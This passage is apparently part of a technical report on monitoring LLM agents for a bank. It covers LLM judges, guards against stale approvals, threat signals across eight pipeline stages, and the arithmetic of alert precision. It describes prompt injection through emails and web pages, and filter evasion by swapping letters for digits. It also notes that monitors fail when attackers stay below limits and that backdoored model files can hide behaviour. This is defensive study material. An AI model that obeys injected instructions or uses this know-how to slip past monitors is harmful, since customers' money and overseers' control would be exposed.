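A bank could easily overlook such a failure if it used an LLM to judge the results. Two people labelled 120 runs by hand and confirmed forbidden changes in 11. Im's standard LLM judge approved 10 or 11 of those 11 runs, even with the policy document, because the conversations ended politely. A judge using a stronger model approved 6 without the policy document. With it, the judge caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct runs.

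A simple program also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred. But it took the expected answer from the benchmark, and a bank wouldn't have that answer for a real customer. It also can't detect a payment of the wrong amount. Im also found that the standard judge gave the same verdict on the same run 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time, so a judge's consistency doesn't show that it is accurate.

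### Approvals that go out of date

A verdict that was correct when the check ran can be wrong by the time the agent acts. Suppose a customer approves a payment, and an employee freezes the account a few seconds before the money moves. The payment should fail, but it should go ahead if the employee only corrected the customer's phone number. Both edits change the account's record, so a program that checks only whether the record has changed can't tell them apart.

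*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared three guards on sixteen operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting access. A second program changed data just before the agent's change took effect.

| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
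| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions for the action no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three let an unsafe action through under the conditions the researchers had declared, so the guard that tests those conditions was clearly the best. But it let through all five additional hazards that the conditions didn't cover.

The test also has to be part of the database command that makes the change. When the data changed at the worst moment, a program that tested the conditions first and made the change in a separate command produced unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as a program without any test. Agent-C avoids this problem only by assuming that no other process changes the data, which isn't true of a bank account.

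Guards that check whether a record has changed compare its version number with an expected one, and they are safer when the program records the expected number than when the LLM supplies it. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the LLM had written in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version, so the guard allowed the action. This never happened when the program recorded the number itself.

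### How much weight the evidence can bear

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, grades the evidence for the field's nine main claims using GRADE, a scheme from medicine. Seven of the claims get the lowest grade, "very low". They may still be true, but further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers, because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The verifier tax rests on a single study that nobody has replicated. The reviewers rated only 6 of the 38 studies as having a low risk of bias, and put AgentSpec and the verifier tax study in the moderate group. The review also has weaknesses, since one person did the original screening and the search ended in May 2026, before LeanGuard appeared.

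The percentages in these papers may not hold for a buyer's own application. The buyer can have the vendor run the buyer's tasks with and without the monitor, and compare the safe success rate, the number of legitimate requests that failed and the number of forbidden actions that got through. Someone other than the vendor should decide which actions were forbidden, using the written policy rather than the vendor's formulas.

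The trial also has to be large enough. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, about 2% of unguarded runs contained a forbidden change. At that rate, about one in twenty trials of 150 ordinary runs would contain none, so even a useless monitor would look perfect. The buyer needs thousands of runs, or a set of deliberate attacks and difficult cases alongside the ordinary runs.

Someone reviewing a claim of 100% conformance should first find out which clauses of the policy have a formula, who checked the formulas, and whether other programs could change the data during the test. The reviewer should also look for a comparison with the same model given the full policy in its prompt.

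## What to record across the whole application, threat by threat

A payment monitor uses the agent's tool calls and the bank's records, which would not reveal a tampered page in the document index, a cache that mixes up two customers, or a model file that someone has replaced. To find these, the bank has to record what happens in the rest of the application. Zhang and colleagues divide an application's work into eight stages in their 2026 paper on threat monitoring, and propose signals for fourteen categories of threat. A signal is a logged quantity or event that may indicate an attack or a failure.

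Their position paper reports no experiment. Its thresholds, such as an alarm when one request uses more than 100,000 tokens, are only examples. Nobody has measured how many attacks the whole set of signals would catch, or how many false alarms it would raise.

### One request in eight stages

The example here is the earlier request to pay the plumber's invoice and say whether the payment needs a second approval. The paper numbers the stages from 1 to 8 and marks retrieval and memory as 3*. It assumes that the client finds and calls tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a standard interface between LLMs and tools.

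| Stage | The plumber request | What the bank can record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User prompt | The customer types the request | Raw text, length, invisible characters, the customer's identity and rate of requests |
| 2. Tool discovery | The client asks which tools are available | The tools, their versions and any recent change |
| 3. Prompt to the LLM | The client combines the bank's instructions, the request and the list of tools | Total length, and the origin and position of each passage |
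| 3*. Retrieval and memory | The application fetches the policy page and notes from earlier conversations | Document numbers, sources and ranks; access decisions; changes to memory; the owner of each cache entry |
| 4. Plan | The LLM requests a mailbox search and, in a later round, a payment | Steps taken, tokens used, repeated requests |
| 5. Tool execution | The client searches the mailbox and sends the payment | Tool, arguments, permission check, format of the result, duration, cost |
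| 6. Final prompt | The client adds the tools' results | The position of each result, and which earlier turns the client kept |
| 7. Final response | The LLM writes its answer | The raw answer and the result of a scan for personal data |
| 8. Delivery | The customer receives the answer | The delivered text, its differences from the raw answer, the customer's feedback |

Every record needs a number that links it to the original request, even when the middle stages repeat. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event, which would cover the payment but not the document index, the cache or the model file.

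An attacker who can edit the log can hide all of this. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore recommends logs that programs can only add to and in which any tampering is evident. A common way to build one uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Each log entry eᵢ gets the hash

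hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

which depends on the entry and on the hash before it. Anyone who alters entry 500 has to recompute every later hash, and a copy of the latest hash on a separate machine will expose the change. The chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when the application wrote it, or whether entries got lost on the way to the log. For lost entries, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events that the client sent with those that the analysis program received.

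### Fourteen threats and a signal for each

Zhang and colleagues list several signals for each category and don't rank them. For each category, the table gives one signal that is fairly specific to the threat, with the stages where it appears.

| Threat | Telling signal | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A document or tool result that should contain only data contains an instruction | 3*, 5 |
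| Adversarial inputs (text or images disguised to evade filters) | The raw text differs greatly from a cleaned version without invisible characters | 1 |
| Response manipulation (gradual steering over many turns) | Safety scores fall from one turn to the next | 1, 3, 6 |
| Denial of service and runaway consumption | One prompt leads to an unusual number of tool calls | 3, 5 |
| Live data poisoning | New documents enter the index from an unapproved source | 3* |
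| Live model poisoning | The model file's hash differs from the trusted value | 2, 5 |
| Sensitive data leakage | A scan finds personal data that nobody removed from an answer | 7, 8 |
| Cross-context disclosure | A cache entry's owner is not the customer who receives it | 3, 3*, 5 |
| Memorisation leakage (recovery of training data) | One user sends a long series of nearly identical prompts | 1 |
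| Model theft | Someone downloads an unusually large amount of data from the store of model files | 2, 5 |
| Watermark removal (erasing the marks that identify AI text) | A detector finds the watermark in the raw answer but not in the delivered text | 8 |
| Model drift | Customers' questions move away from a reference set | 1, 3 |
| Misinformation | An answer makes a definite claim on weak evidence | 8 |
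| Misuse | An action with serious consequences has no approval in its record | 5, 8 |

The stage numbers are only a rough guide. Stage 5 appears in thirteen of the paper's fourteen categories, partly because Zhang and colleagues use it for things that have little to do with running tools. An engineer who logged only live requests would miss a replaced model file, which they place at stages 2 and 5, because, as they note, the attack happens largely in the systems that deploy the model, before any customer asks a question.

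A bank that rents its model from a provider can check its own documents, caches and tool calls, but only the provider can compute the hash of the model file or check whether a graphics card's memory still holds another customer's text.

### Instructions hidden in documents and tool results

The assistant retrieves a page of the policy manual to answer the question about a second approval. The bank can store a hash of the page when a manager approves it and recompute the hash at every retrieval. A mismatch means the text has changed since the approval. Planned updates and intruders' edits both change the hash, so the log also needs to include the page's provenance (its source, author and last change).

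Staff can use the document numbers in the log to look for patterns across conversations, such as a page that keeps turning up when the assistant breaks a rule. A page that ranks near the top for unrelated questions from many customers is also suspicious, because it suggests that somebody wrote it to turn up in many searches.

Hashes don't help with the plumber's email, because the bank has no approved version to compare it with. For tool results, Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the format. Suppose a tool that looks up whether an account is frozen should return only "true" or "false". If it returns a sentence, a few lines of code can detect the problem without interpreting the sentence. But a tool that reads email has to return free text, so a planted instruction would pass the format check.

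For free text, Zhang and colleagues propose a classifier that recognizes when data turns into instructions. In one of their examples, an email search returns a message asking the agent to delete a project folder in order to clear the cache. Ordinary invoices also contain instructions, such as a request to pay by Friday into the account below, so a classifier that flagged every request would flag much of the mail. Zhang and colleagues also want the log to record whether outside text comes last in the prompt, since LLMs are more likely to follow what they read at the end. They think this position helps an attack succeed but does not cause it.

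Filters that look for suspicious wording are easy to evade. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Hackett and colleagues in which attackers replaced letters with digits. The altered instructions passed commercial filters, including ones from Microsoft and Meta, at rates of up to 100%, and the target model still followed them. Counting invisible characters wouldn't detect this substitution, because digits are visible, but the altered text might split into an unusual number of tokens for its length.

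The origin of a value is harder to disguise than suspicious wording. If the account number in a payment appears only in an email, the payee rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested flags the payment however the email is worded. For payments, the bank's most dangerous action, checking where a value came from is probably more useful than any scan for suspicious phrases.

### Runaway consumption

An agent can use up a day's computing budget without giving a wrong answer or making a forbidden payment. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a prompt asks for ten tasks, ten subtasks for each, and a web search for every subtask, which makes 100 searches. The prompt then tells the agent to repeat the process until it finds an impossible task. Operators can detect this by logging the number of tool calls per prompt, the number of steps, the tokens used so far, and any repeated requests.

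Such loops also happen without an attacker. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a research agent that called a web search with incorrect arguments, received an error and kept retrying the same call. Counting identical failed calls would catch the loop.

The total number of calls is less specific, and each application needs its own baseline for it. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 302 tasks modelled on work at Uber, where most of them work. The tasks need 28.5 tool calls on average, and 260 of them are harmless. An alarm at twenty calls would probably flag much ordinary work there, whereas a bank's assistant that answers questions about fees might never need more than five.

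A drop in the cache hit rate can also be a sign of an attack. An attacker can bypass the cache by adding a few random characters to the same question each time, so that the client treats every copy as new and the LLM has to answer it again. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the hit rate drops from 40% to 2%. With 10,000 requests, the LLM would then have to answer 9,800 instead of 6,000, an increase of 63%.

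A restart that empties the cache also lowers the hit rate, as does a new product that everyone asks about in different words. The log should therefore include a measure of how similar the prompts are in meaning. Thousands of prompts with different hashes and nearly the same meaning suggest an attack, particularly if they come from one user whose costs are rising while the number of completed tasks stays the same.

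### Data that crosses between customers

Ben received Anna's overdraft limit because the client had indexed its cache only by the wording of the question. If every cache entry also records its owner, the bank can write an exact rule for this kind of leak:

CacheHit(e, u) ⇒ Shared(e) ∨ Owner(e, u)

Whenever the client uses cache entry e to answer user u, either the entry is open to everyone or it belongs to u. The predicate Shared covers general answers, such as the fee for exceeding an overdraft. Without it, the monitor would raise an alarm each time the client reused one user's general answer for another user. Anna's entry contained both the general fee and the private limit, so the client has to treat the whole entry as private.

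This check needs no LLM. The client can run it before using the entry, which prevents the leak instead of merely recording it. (A better cache index would also prevent it, but the check still catches the next programmer who gets the index wrong.)

Text can also leak without a cache entry that has an owner, such as when a task fails halfway and the machine that takes over still holds text from somebody else's session. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how long a machine takes to clear its memory after a session ends. They also suggest canary tokens, unique strings that the operator plants in one customer's context and searches for in everyone else's answers.

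A random string of twenty letters practically never occurs by chance, so one match is close to proof of a leak. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because the LLM may repeat Anna's limit and leave out the string next to it. It would also be better for a bank to plant the strings in test accounts, because a string in a real customer's account could appear in that customer's own answer.

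### Personal data in answers and in logs

The most direct way to detect a data leak is to scan the finished answer for names, addresses, account numbers and similar details. According to Zhang and colleagues, the most urgent case is when the scan has found something sensitive and the record shows that nobody removed it. A bank's scan also has to establish whose data it has found, since Anna's balance belongs in an answer to Anna. This requires the same record of owners that the cache needs.

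Data can also leak earlier, during retrieval. In another of the paper's examples, a junior developer asks about a project's financial risks, and the search returns part of a restricted file on salaries because it ranks documents by similarity to the question without checking the developer's permissions. A log that links each user and question to the documents retrieved lets a program check permissions afterwards. The log also reveals users who ask unusually broad questions to retrieve as many documents as possible.

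The log can itself leak sensitive data. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel agent that books a flight correctly while its logging software stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text. Their own scheme adds to this risk because it calls for logging raw prompts and comparing raw answers with the versions that customers receive, so the bank has to keep the text that its filters removed.

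One safeguard is to measure redaction coverage, the share of sensitive fields that the application masks before writing them to the log. A fall in coverage is a useful warning. But the measure counts only fields that someone has labelled as sensitive, so coverage can be 100% while customers' medical details are logged unmasked in an unlabelled "comments" field.

The bank can reduce the risk in several ways, each of which makes some signals unavailable:

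| Measure | What the bank can still check | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Don't record prompts and answers | Timing, costs, tools, document numbers | Any search for suspicious text |
| Mask personal data before it leaves the application | The wording around the masked values | Whether two records contain the same account number |
| Store hashes instead of values | Whether two values are identical, or a document has changed | The meaning of the text |
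| Restrict access and delete old records | Everything, for a limited time | Evidence for attacks that come to light later |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older text from an open-source project that sets common formats for such records, requires any software that can capture prompts to let users turn the capture off. *Traccia* (2026) describes a monitoring platform that masks personal data inside the application, before any records leave it. The platform finds this data by matching patterns, which works well for card numbers but is likely to miss a sentence that reveals a customer's illness.

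*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* recommends storing hashes of tool arguments and results. A plain hash does little to protect short values. A ten-digit account number has only ten billion possible values, so an ordinary computer can hash them all within an hour and find the match. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this as long as the key is stored outside the log.

Uber's system records employees' full prompts, and Li and colleagues describe how the company protects these records. Software removes passwords and other secrets where it can, only security staff have access, and the company keeps the records for 13 months. Its legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before launch. A bank could reasonably be stricter with its customers' conversations, for instance by keeping the full text for only a few weeks and the hashes, document numbers and tool names for longer.

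### Where checks against domain rules fit

A monitor that checks answers against the policy manual also produces signals, mainly of misinformation and misuse, two of the fourteen categories. If the assistant answers that a payment of 12,000 euros needs no second approval, the failed check is a signal of misinformation. A payment to an account that the customer never approved is a signal of misuse. In both cases the log should contain the rule, the verdict and the extracted facts, including any that the monitor marked as unknown.

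For these categories, formal rules are more precise than most of the signals Zhang and colleagues propose. To detect misuse, for example, they suggest looking for unusual arguments, such as a very large amount sent with a tool that usually moves less than $1,000. A customer buying a car would trigger that alarm, but an attacker asking for $900 wouldn't. A rule about approved payees handles both cases correctly, provided the customer has approved the car dealer. To detect misinformation, they suggest having a second model compare claims with a trusted collection of texts. Where the bank has written rules, a solver can check some of these claims and identify the rule that an answer breaks.

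Rule checks are little help in detecting the other threats. During a flood of nearly identical questions, every answer may comply with the manual while the bill keeps growing. A replaced model may answer correctly for months until a particular phrase activates its hidden behaviour. The cache rule is a partial exception because it is a formal rule, but checking it requires facts about the system that no answer contains.

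The rate of failed checks can still be a useful but indirect signal of model drift. If 1% of answers broke a rule last month and 4% do this month, the model, the documents or the customers' questions have probably changed, though the rate alone doesn't show which. The share of answers from which the monitor can't extract any facts is equally worth tracking, because a change in the model's style can disable a check without causing any violations.

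In the only measurement of how much policy checks add to attack detection, they made almost no difference. Li and colleagues removed the policy lookup from Uber's detector, and the share of attacks it caught went from 66.7% to 67.5%. They conclude that most attacks in their benchmark violate obvious security properties that a detector can recognize without consulting a policy. The policies covered security and compliance at a technology company, and an LLM interpreted them, so the result is weak evidence about formal rules for payments, where the policy defines what counts as harm.

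### Public catalogues of threats

Zhang and colleagues took their fourteen categories from a then unpublished Singaporean technical reference. Singapore Standards has since published it as *Cybersecurity practices for large language model applications* (TR 147:2026, 85 pages). It applies to organisations that develop, deploy, integrate or maintain LLM systems, and they can adapt its recommendations to their size and risk tolerance. It covers ethics, transparency and explainability only where they affect security. The document is for sale, and its public overview doesn't list the threats, so a bank that wants to follow the reference should check the paper's table against the final version before building on the table.

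On 17 June 2026, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also published voluntary guidance on securing agents, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* reports.

The lists from OWASP, a non-profit for software security, are free. In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which it says draws on thousands of real security incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

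1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Most of the OWASP entries have a counterpart in the fourteen categories, sometimes under another name. Excessive agency, for example, overlaps with misuse through tools that have too many permissions. Watermark removal and model drift have no separate OWASP entry. The fourteen categories have no heading for improper output handling, where an application passes an LLM's answer to another program without checking it. If the bank's assistant writes a database query and the client runs it without checking it, the bank needs a signal that isn't in the paper's table.

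OWASP has a separate list for agents, and its December 2025 announcement links the entries to incidents (OWASP, 2025). The first entry is goal hijacking, as in EchoLeak, where hidden prompts made an assistant send out data. The second is the misuse of legitimate tools, as in an incident involving Amazon Q. For a bank whose assistant sends payments, this list is at least as relevant as the one for LLM applications.

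MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that separates tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve) from techniques (how they do it). The 2026 OWASP list cross-references ATLAS, which makes it easier for security teams to file LLM incidents alongside their other incidents. Li and colleagues combined ATLAS and OWASP with published incidents and Uber's own records to identify 17 techniques under five tactics. By their count, earlier benchmarks for agents covered between three and six of the 17, so a detector can do well on a public benchmark without being tested on most kinds of attack.

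A bank can use these catalogues to check that it hasn't forgotten a threat. Zhang and colleagues' paper is more specific about what to log for each threat, so a team could use the OWASP list to set priorities and the paper to choose which signals to log.

### A common format for the records

The bank's client, retrieval system and payment tools may come from different suppliers. If each uses its own names for the same things, nobody can follow a request through all eight stages. OpenTelemetry addresses this with spans, each of which records one operation's start time, duration and status, and links to the operation that caused it. A search of the mailbox would be one span, linked to the agent's step that requested it.

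OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers spans for model calls and agents, events for inputs and outputs, and metrics. The span for a model call takes its name from the type of operation and the model, so that programs from different suppliers can recognize it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the format's status as "Development", so names can still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. A bank can use the conventions now, but it should record which version it uses, because a renamed field could silently disable an alarm.

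*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of how to locate faults in agents, counts 64 spans in a typical run of an agent that queries databases. At that rate, 10,000 conversations a day would produce 640,000 spans. The study also found that records of model calls and tool calls are not enough to diagnose a fault. A trace needs each agent's identity, any guardrail decisions and the messages between agents.

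A common format specifies how to record a signal but not which signals to record. The bank will probably have to define its own fields for details such as a cache entry's owner or the hash of an approved policy page.

### Detection and overhead in working systems

Uber's system, Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR), is the closest thing to a test of such monitoring at scale. When Li and colleagues described it, it had been running for more than ten months and covered over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Its sensor reads the histories that coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code store on employees' computers. It uses them to reconstruct the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls with their results, and the installed tools.

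The other records are hard to interpret without the prompt. If an agent reads a secret login key and then contacts a website, ordinary security software records a file access and a network connection, both of which are common. If the log also shows that the user asked only for a summary of a support ticket, the same two events look like theft.

The sensor runs once an hour and takes 0.182 seconds on average, so its overhead is negligible, but an attack can be over long before the next run. Uber found that leaked passwords had often left the company by the time anyone saw the alert, and it added a filter that blocks prompts containing secrets before they reach the assistant. Of the 212 credentials this filter flagged, 206 were real. Li and colleagues don't report how many it missed.

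An LLM then examines the records for attacks. On Li and colleagues' own benchmark and on a selection of 93 AgentDojo tasks, ADR did better than three earlier detectors:

| Detector | Uber benchmark: attacks caught (of 42) | Uber benchmark: harmless tasks flagged (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks caught (of 38) | AgentDojo: harmless tasks flagged (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
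| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

LlamaFirewall, from Meta, caught 37 of 38 attacks on AgentDojo but only 8 of 42 on the Uber benchmark, which supports the warning about narrow benchmarks. The comparison favours ADR because ADR's designers also built the benchmark and ADR can read the source code of the tools an agent uses. Without that access, it caught 57% of the attacks instead of 67%. It was weakest on abuse of permissions, where it caught one attack in five.

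Zero false alarms in 260 harmless tasks is a strong result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1%. At 10,000 sessions a day, that could mean more than 100 false alarms daily. In Uber's daily use, analysts judged 49% of the alerts that reached them to be false. Many of those came from long, complicated sessions.

AgentSight, a system built by Zheng, Yu and colleagues, collects its data from outside the application. It uses eBPF, a Linux technology for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One program reads the agent's exchanges with the LLM where the computer decrypts them. Another records system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

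AgentSight then has to work out which LLM response caused which system calls. It follows the chain of programs that the agent started, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response, and searches the system calls for file names, addresses or commands from the response. A second LLM reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

This approach catches actions that an application's own log can miss. If an agent runs a script, the application may record one successful tool call even though the script starts five other programs. In one test, an agent had to download and build a program, and a hidden prompt on a web page made it send the computer's list of user accounts to another server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second LLM flagged the actions as not fitting the task.

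On three programming tasks, AgentSight slowed the agent by between 0.4% and 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. Its ability to detect attacks is much less certain, because Zheng, Yu and colleagues describe three case studies, only one of which involves an attack, and report neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors teams of agents. The system builds a graph with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as edges, and an LLM looks for suspicious nodes, edges and paths. This could reveal an attack that passes through several agents, even if none of them does anything alarming alone, but the evaluation consists of only two case studies.

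Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, which monitors system calls in the kernel and compares them with the user's request. When it finds a violation, it stops the program responsible, gives the agent an explanation, and lets the agent continue with its task. They tested it on their own benchmark with 126 attack runs and four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.1. Depending on the model, Argus stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks, with a mean of 74.1%, and the agents kept at least 96.8% of their usefulness.

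Kernel monitoring suits agents that run commands and edit files, which all of these tests required, but the bank's assistant mostly calls remote services. A payment to the plumber and a payment to a thief can produce the same system calls, because both are encrypted messages to the same payment server. To tell them apart, the bank has to record the payee and the source of the account number in the client before sending the message.

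## From recorded signals to alerts and incident response

Once the bank records the payee and the origin of every account number, a program has to pick out the few records that a person should review. It can use a fixed limit, a comparison with normal behaviour, a trained classifier, or a combination of weak signals from the same session.

### Limits, baselines and classifiers

A fixed limit, such as an alarm when one request uses more than 100,000 tokens, takes few resources and is easy to explain to an auditor. But anyone who guesses the limit can stay below it. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a user who repeatedly comes close to a quota without exceeding it as suspicious, so the log has to keep near misses as well as alarms.

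Some monitors compute a safety score after every step and raise an alarm when the score falls below a threshold λ. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk of such a monitor as

R(λ) = P(sₜ < λ for some step t | the run is safe)

where sₜ is the score at step t. A higher λ catches more unsafe runs but also causes more false alarms. The words "for some step t" matter a lot in long runs. If every step of a safe run has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a run of twenty steps has an 18% chance of at least one.

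Real alarms are not independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to catch calls that leak data. At a nominal rate of 5% per call, flags would have appeared in about 69% of episodes if they had been independent. They appeared in 59%, because they clustered in the same episodes. Engineers should therefore measure false alarms per conversation if reviewers will have to read whole conversations.

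A baseline replaces the common limit with a comparison to each customer's own history. If Anna sends four payments a week on average, with a standard deviation of two, a week with twelve payments is four standard deviations above her mean. A shop that sends 200 a week might send twelve in a slow morning. New customers have no history, so the bank has to use a baseline from similar accounts.

Baselines can also describe all customers together. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

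D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i))

where P(i) is today's share of questions on topic i and Q(i) is the share in a trusted reference period. The result is zero if the shares are identical. Suppose questions about fees fall from 70% to 40%, questions about payments rise from 20% to 40%, and the rest rise from 10% to 20%. The divergence is then 0.19 with natural logarithms. That number means little until the bank has compared it with the values from ordinary weeks.

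An attacker who changes behaviour slowly can shift a baseline that the program keeps updating. A fixed reference set prevents this, but it goes out of date when the bank launches a new product. Keeping both takes little extra effort, and a growing gap between them is worth investigating.

Classifiers learn to distinguish attacks from harmless text using labelled examples. They struggle most with ambiguous language, since a long but legitimate instruction can look just like an attempt to override the bank's own instructions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a stricter classifier lets fewer attacks through but annoys users more. They call for companies to share their collections of suspicious patterns and keep adding to them.

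More examples may help less than this suggests if they come from a different source than the runs being monitored. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of agent runs, and tested them on AgentDojo. The detectors' AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless run, was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of the detectors reached 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo runs.

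New tools cause a similar problem. The ranking of the detectors reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls involved tools from the training data, so a bank that adds tools to its assistant should retest its detector. Detectors also do worse against attackers who adapt to them, and only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited tested this.

### How many alerts are real

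Let π be the share of runs that contain an attack, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of alerts that are real, called precision, is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The generic rules of Kekatos and colleagues detect 70.1% of attacks but also flag 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, only about one alert in 420 is real. A bank with 10,000 runs a day would get about 2,900 alerts daily. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them would take 31 people a full working day and uncover seven attacks.

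Half the alerts are real when real and false alerts are equally common, so πd = (1 − π)f. With the same detection rate, this gives

f = 0.701 × 0.001 / 0.999 ≈ 0.07%

or one false alarm in about 1,400 harmless runs. The daily queue would shrink to 14 alerts, which one person could review in 70 minutes. Better detection can't achieve this. If the rules caught every attack but still flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, one alert in 294 would be real.

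Showing that a monitor is this good also requires a large test. Even if a vendor's monitor raises no false alarms during the test, the bank needs about 4,300 harmless runs to be 95% confident that the actual false-alarm rate is below 0.07%. AgentDojo has only 123 harmless runs with GPT-4o.

The same arithmetic is easier to use in the form of odds:

real alerts / false alerts = π/(1 − π) × d/f

The last factor, d/f, is the likelihood ratio, which is 2.40 for the generic rules. In the banking tasks, restricting the payment rule to unknown payees raised the ratio from 1.80 to 2.92. But at one attack per 1,000 runs, the ratio has to reach 999 for half the alerts to be real attacks.

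Published precision figures often come from tests with far more attacks. *StepShield* (2026) reports that 60% of the alerts from its LLM judge were real "even at realistic base rates", but the rate it used was 8.1%, which for the bank would mean 810 rogue runs a day. Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in the mixed test sets they audited. They tested two detectors of their own choosing at a rate of 2%: a simple model trained on tool use, with an AUROC of 0.879, and AlignmentCheck, Meta's released LLM monitor, running on an open model. If each detector's error rates stayed the same, the share of real alerts would fall as follows:

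| Detector | Likelihood ratio | Real alerts at 8.1% attacks | At 2% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepShield's pattern-based filter | 1.1 | 9% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Generic temporal rules | 2.4 | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Simple trained model | 4.0 | 26% | 8% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck | 5.2 | 31% | 10% | 0.5% |
| StepShield's LLM judge | 17.0 | 60% | 26% | 1.7% |

The rows can't be used to rank the detectors because the test data differed. Even for a single detector, the result depends on which harmless runs the test includes. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only the share of harmless runs that resemble attacks, the trained model's precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

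Conventional security teams have long had this problem. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

### Combining signals from one session

An email that contains an instruction is weak evidence of an attack, and so is a payment to an unknown account. It is more suspicious if the assistant reads such an email and then makes such a payment in the same session. To detect this, the program has to link records from different stages by request number. Zhang and colleagues suggest similar combinations, such as privileged access to stored model files followed by a large transfer of data out of the company.

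If two signals are independent both among attacks and among harmless runs, their likelihood ratios multiply. In an invented example, each signal appears in 80% of attacks and 2% of harmless runs, so both appear in 64% of attacks and 0.04% of harmless runs. In a million runs with 1,000 attacks, alerting only when both appear gives 640 real alerts and about 400 false ones, so 62% of alerts are real.

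The signals are probably not independent, though. For example, a new plumber's first invoice contains both an instruction to pay and an account number the bank has never seen. If half of the harmless runs with the first signal also have the second, both appear in 1% of harmless runs instead of 0.04%. The 640 real alerts then come with 9,990 false ones, so only 6% of the alerts are real. Adding a third signal that invoices also trigger would hardly help. A signal with a different source of error, such as a login from a computer the customer has never used, would help more.

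Requiring every signal to fire also misses attacks. For half the alerts to be real, the bank would need eight independent signals as weak as the generic rules, and all eight would fire in only 6% of attacks. It is usually better to add the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and raise an alarm when the total is high enough. A missing signal then lowers the total without ruling out an alarm. This still assumes the signals are independent, so the bank has to check how often they occur together in its own harmless traffic.

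### Sending a small share to an LLM

Interpreting a conversation usually requires an LLM, which adds delay. Zhang and colleagues recommend using lightweight, fixed filters to inspect everything and an LLM to review only the risky or ambiguous cases. The bank can save more time by caching results and inspecting only the new text in each turn.

The following calculation uses invented numbers. The bank receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A filter takes 5 milliseconds per request and flags 90% of attacks and 3% of harmless requests. An LLM takes 4 seconds to review each flagged request and confirms 95% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless ones.

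| | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the filter | 90 | 2,997 |
| Confirmed by the LLM | 86 | 60 |

The LLM reviews 3.1% of requests, so the average delay is

5 ms + 0.031 × 4,000 ms ≈ 128 ms

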